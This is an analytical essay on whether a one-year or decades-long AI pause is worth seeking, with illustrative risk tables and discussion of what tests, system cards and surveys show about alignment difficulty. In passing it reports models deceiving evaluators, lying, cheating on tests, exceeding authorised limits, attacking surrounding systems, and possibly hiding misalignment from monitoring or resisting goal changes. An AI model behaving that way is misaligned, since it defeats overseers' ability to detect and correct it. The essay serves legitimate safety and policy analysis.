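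They also disagreed about why decades might be necessary. Greenblatt thought people only had to get as far as a handoff. They could build test cases of misaligned models and see which remedies worked. He doubted that they would need to try more than about 32 combinations of promising methods, provided they could reliably detect the misalignment. But he warned that a remedy might merely replace detectable misalignment with a kind they couldn't detect. Arnold replied that guarding against this would take real philosophical skill. Greenblatt agreed that careful conceptual thinking might be necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders might do it badly, but he did not accept that it would take 10 to 30 years.

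Arnold then suggested that help from AI could shorten the pause to between three and ten years. People would run AI systems they didn't fully trust, though not for too long or too fast, alongside weaker ones they mostly trusted. He didn't think this made the politics any easier, because the world would be in turmoil and the necessary changes to global institutions would be about as far from what politicians now accept as a 20-year moratorium is. But the shorter estimate does bring the two men closer on substance. If three years might be enough, a one-year pause covers a third of the time needed instead of a tenth or less, and governments would have to extend it by two years rather than by decades.

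### Which pause to seek

A pause can be well worth having even if people should spend their effort on getting a different one. Greenblatt's strategy depends on how much each pause would help and how much a given effort would raise the chances of getting that pause.

The table keeps his figures for the one-year pause and adds an invented assumption that a 20-year pause would cut the risk to 5%, however difficult alignment is. The last column shows how effective an effort for the long pause must be, relative to one for the short pause, for the two efforts to be equally worthwhile.

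| Chance of a hard case | Risk without a pause | Cut by one year | Cut by 20 years | Long pause is the better aim if the same effort helps it at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 20 points | 35 points | 57% as much |
| 15% | 46% | 18 points | 41 points | 43% as much |
| 50% | 68% | 10.5 points | 63 points | 17% as much |

Suppose a campaign could make either a one-year pause 20 percentage points more likely or a 20-year pause two points more likely. At Greenblatt's 5%, campaigning for the short pause lowers the risk by four points, and campaigning for the long one lowers it by 0.7. At 50%, the reductions are 2.1 and 1.3 points, so the short pause is still the better aim. But if the campaign could make the long pause four points more likely, it would lower the risk by 2.5 points at 50%, and the long pause would be the better aim. Greenblatt's claim that even 50% wouldn't change his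 strategy therefore holds only if the short pause is far easier to get than the long one.

These calculations assume that success in one campaign doesn't affect the other. If a short pause made a long one impossible, people who wanted the long one might have reason to refuse the short one. On the table's figures, someone at 50% should refuse only if the long pause would otherwise have more than about a one-in-six chance of happening, and for someone at 5% that threshold rises to 57%. Few people think a 20-year pause is that likely, so fear of preventing one is rarely a good enough reason to turn down a one-year pause.

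The short pause might just as easily make the 20-year pause more likely. Suppose the 20-year pause has a 2% chance of happening without the short pause and a 10% chance with it. For the person at 50%, the short pause is then worth about 14.5 points instead of 10.5. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has argued that when one person or company stops, it becomes easier for others to stop too. A one-year pause would also give governments practice in checking that everyone had stopped. On the other hand, companies might use the year to present themselves as responsible, and politicians might feel that they had dealt with the problem.

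Campaigning for the long pause also has side effects. In remarks quoted in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill worries that people who hear that only a decades-long ban can save them will conclude that nothing is worth doing. He also worries that they might accept bad tradeoffs, such as concentrating AI development so heavily that a few people could misuse it to take power. He is unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares do more good or harm by promoting their message.

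*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes how a conversation with antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, made one supporter of a pause more wary. Antra doubted that restrictions on training new AIs could last more than three or four years before someone broke them. AI is useful even in secret, unlike weapons that deter only when others know about them, and a great deal of computing power is already untracked. Antra also thought politics would make it almost impossible to lift a pause. The law could then stay in force while training continued in secret.

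If antra is right about the three or four years, the thirty-year pause in the earlier table is impossible, and the choice is among shorter ones. This would be bad news for anyone in the near-pessimistic row, but it wouldn't lower the value of a year to anyone in the intermediate rows. Antra also opposed short pauses, because fearful governments would probably write bad rules, and AIs that saw people as adversaries might be harder to align. The supporter still wanted a slowdown, with its rules worked out well in advance.

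### How test results bear on difficulty

Evidence should change someone's view of how hard alignment is only if it is more likely under one view than another. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a new model passes a safety audit. If models pass 90% of the time when alignment is easy, and 80% of the time when it is hard because some hide their aims, the pass lowers the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 47%. A failure would raise it to 67%. Anthropic warned in 2023 that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI exists. If so, passing a test would be only weak evidence that alignment is easy, as in this example.

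By this reasoning, a failed test deserves more weight than a typical clean result. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Such a failure is evidence against the bottom of Martin's scale, where ordinary training is enough to make a model follow its instructions. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company in a hurry may have done that training badly.

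If a test catches such a fault, the model was not hiding it successfully. If a later version soon passes, its developers have either fixed the fault, which would fit the easier levels, or only trained away its symptoms, which could happen at any level. Either way, we do not learn how a system that could defeat its developers would behave.

Much of the good news comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's abilities and safety. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in tests where an earlier model often did. This is a real improvement in behaviour, and it supports the claim in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models are becoming better aligned. But one critic of that essay objected that companies keep training against whatever misalignment they can see, so their models will eventually look aligned whether or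 not they are. The critic added that OpenAI doesn't make the case in its system cards that monitoring would catch what the tests miss.

The essay argued in its defence that tests and monitoring, though imperfect, limit the gap between how aligned a model looks and how aligned it is. That seems fair for models in daily use, since serious misbehaviour tends to come out, although the summer's incidents revealed more severe misalignment than Anthropic's audits had. The defence is much weaker for a superintelligence, because people might not survive the first serious misbehaviour they failed to predict.

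Leike based his optimism on a more informative test. Some theories predicted that heavy reinforcement learning would give models harmful goals and teach them to deceive. Among early models trained this way, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on programming tests. Yet by January 2026 Leike thought alignment looked increasingly solvable despite the much larger use of reinforcement learning. Alignment methods could have failed this test, so passing it is some evidence for his view, but the models were still too weak to take over.

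### Surveys and changes of mind

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports a median answer of 25% and a mean of 34% among the 59 who agreed to publish theirs. One reader objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their outlook and given them memos arguing for it. The reader guessed that the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. A much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, now several years old, found that about 40% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%.

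Such surveys show that neither pessimists nor optimists can claim a consensus, but they provide little information about T. An attendee who answered 25% might think that alignment needs only two more years of work and companies won't wait for it, or that it needs thirty and governments probably will wait. A one-year pause would be worth far more in the first case.

Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that the Anthropic leaders who think most about misalignment put its risk at about a fifth of his own estimate, while the estimates of many of the company's alignment researchers were closer to his. If he was right, people who work with the same models and see the same results can differ about fivefold in their estimates, and more results of the same kind may not lead them to agree.

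Many people became more worried in the summer of 2026. A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack became public, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon polled people on whether models were more or less aligned than a year earlier, and researchers still sounded optimistic. Afterwards, Irving wrote that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading AI company. Mowshowitz didn't yet agree that a full pause was warranted, but he was much less sure than two weeks earlier. Mo Bavarian of OpenAI, who had considered alignment work premature a few years before, now called it the most critical thing facing people.

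Much of this alarm was about the companies. OpenAI overlooked the message board, for example, which was a failure of supervision. That should make people less confident that developers would use an alignment solution properly, but it doesn't show that a solution will take longer to find. A short pause can do a lot to improve supervision, so people who were shocked by the failure have good reason to want one. These changes of mind shouldn't count as many separate pieces of evidence, since most were reactions to the same event.

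Another commentator thought people were reading too much into the models' goals, and compared a cyber evaluation to locking someone with a drinking problem in a liquor shop and then noting that they drink. In ordinary use, the same models worked unsupervised on hard problems without looking for ways to break into other systems. This is consistent with a fault that developers could fix by changing how they train and test models. But the reassurance is limited, because a superintelligence would meet many situations that nobody had tested, and people could not count on keeping it away from all the bad ones.

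OpenAI's chief scientist has called for "extreme caution" because he expects AI progress to continue until AI drives its own development. This is mainly a claim about b, the time available, not T. If b falls from one research-year to six months, a one-year pause becomes worth slightly more in the intermediate rows of the table but is still worth almost nothing in the near-pessimistic row.

### What would be better evidence

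*How difficult is AI alignment*, a follow-up to Martin's scale, looks for observations that people should expect at different levels of difficulty. These range from simple reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, to models that deceive their overseers or interfere with their own training. Much of the behavior that alarmed people in 2026 began as an attempt to do well on a test, which is closer to the easy end of the scale. A model caught resisting changes to its goals during training would be much stronger evidence for the upper levels.

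Researchers could also look for such evidence deliberately. Shavit suggests taking old training environments, removing every opportunity to cheat, and training a model on them to see whether it still cheats. If it didn't, a large part of today's misalignment would come from careless training, and researchers could fix that part in a few months. If it did, they would have to look for a deeper cause. Shavit contrasts this with fixing whichever kind of cheating was most common in the last run, which makes models usable for a time while the underlying problem grows.

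Arnold and Greenblatt both see promise in studying how a model's behaviour carries over to harder tasks. Researchers might train a model on easy tasks, check that it behaves well on somewhat harder ones, and predict what it will do on tasks that are harder still. If their predictions were repeatedly right, Arnold would have some of the understanding he wants, and Greenblatt would have better grounds for a handoff. Arnold thinks it would still take philosophical skill to know which predictions matter. A superintelligence would also face tasks whose results no human could check, so people would eventually have to rely on the pattern continuing.
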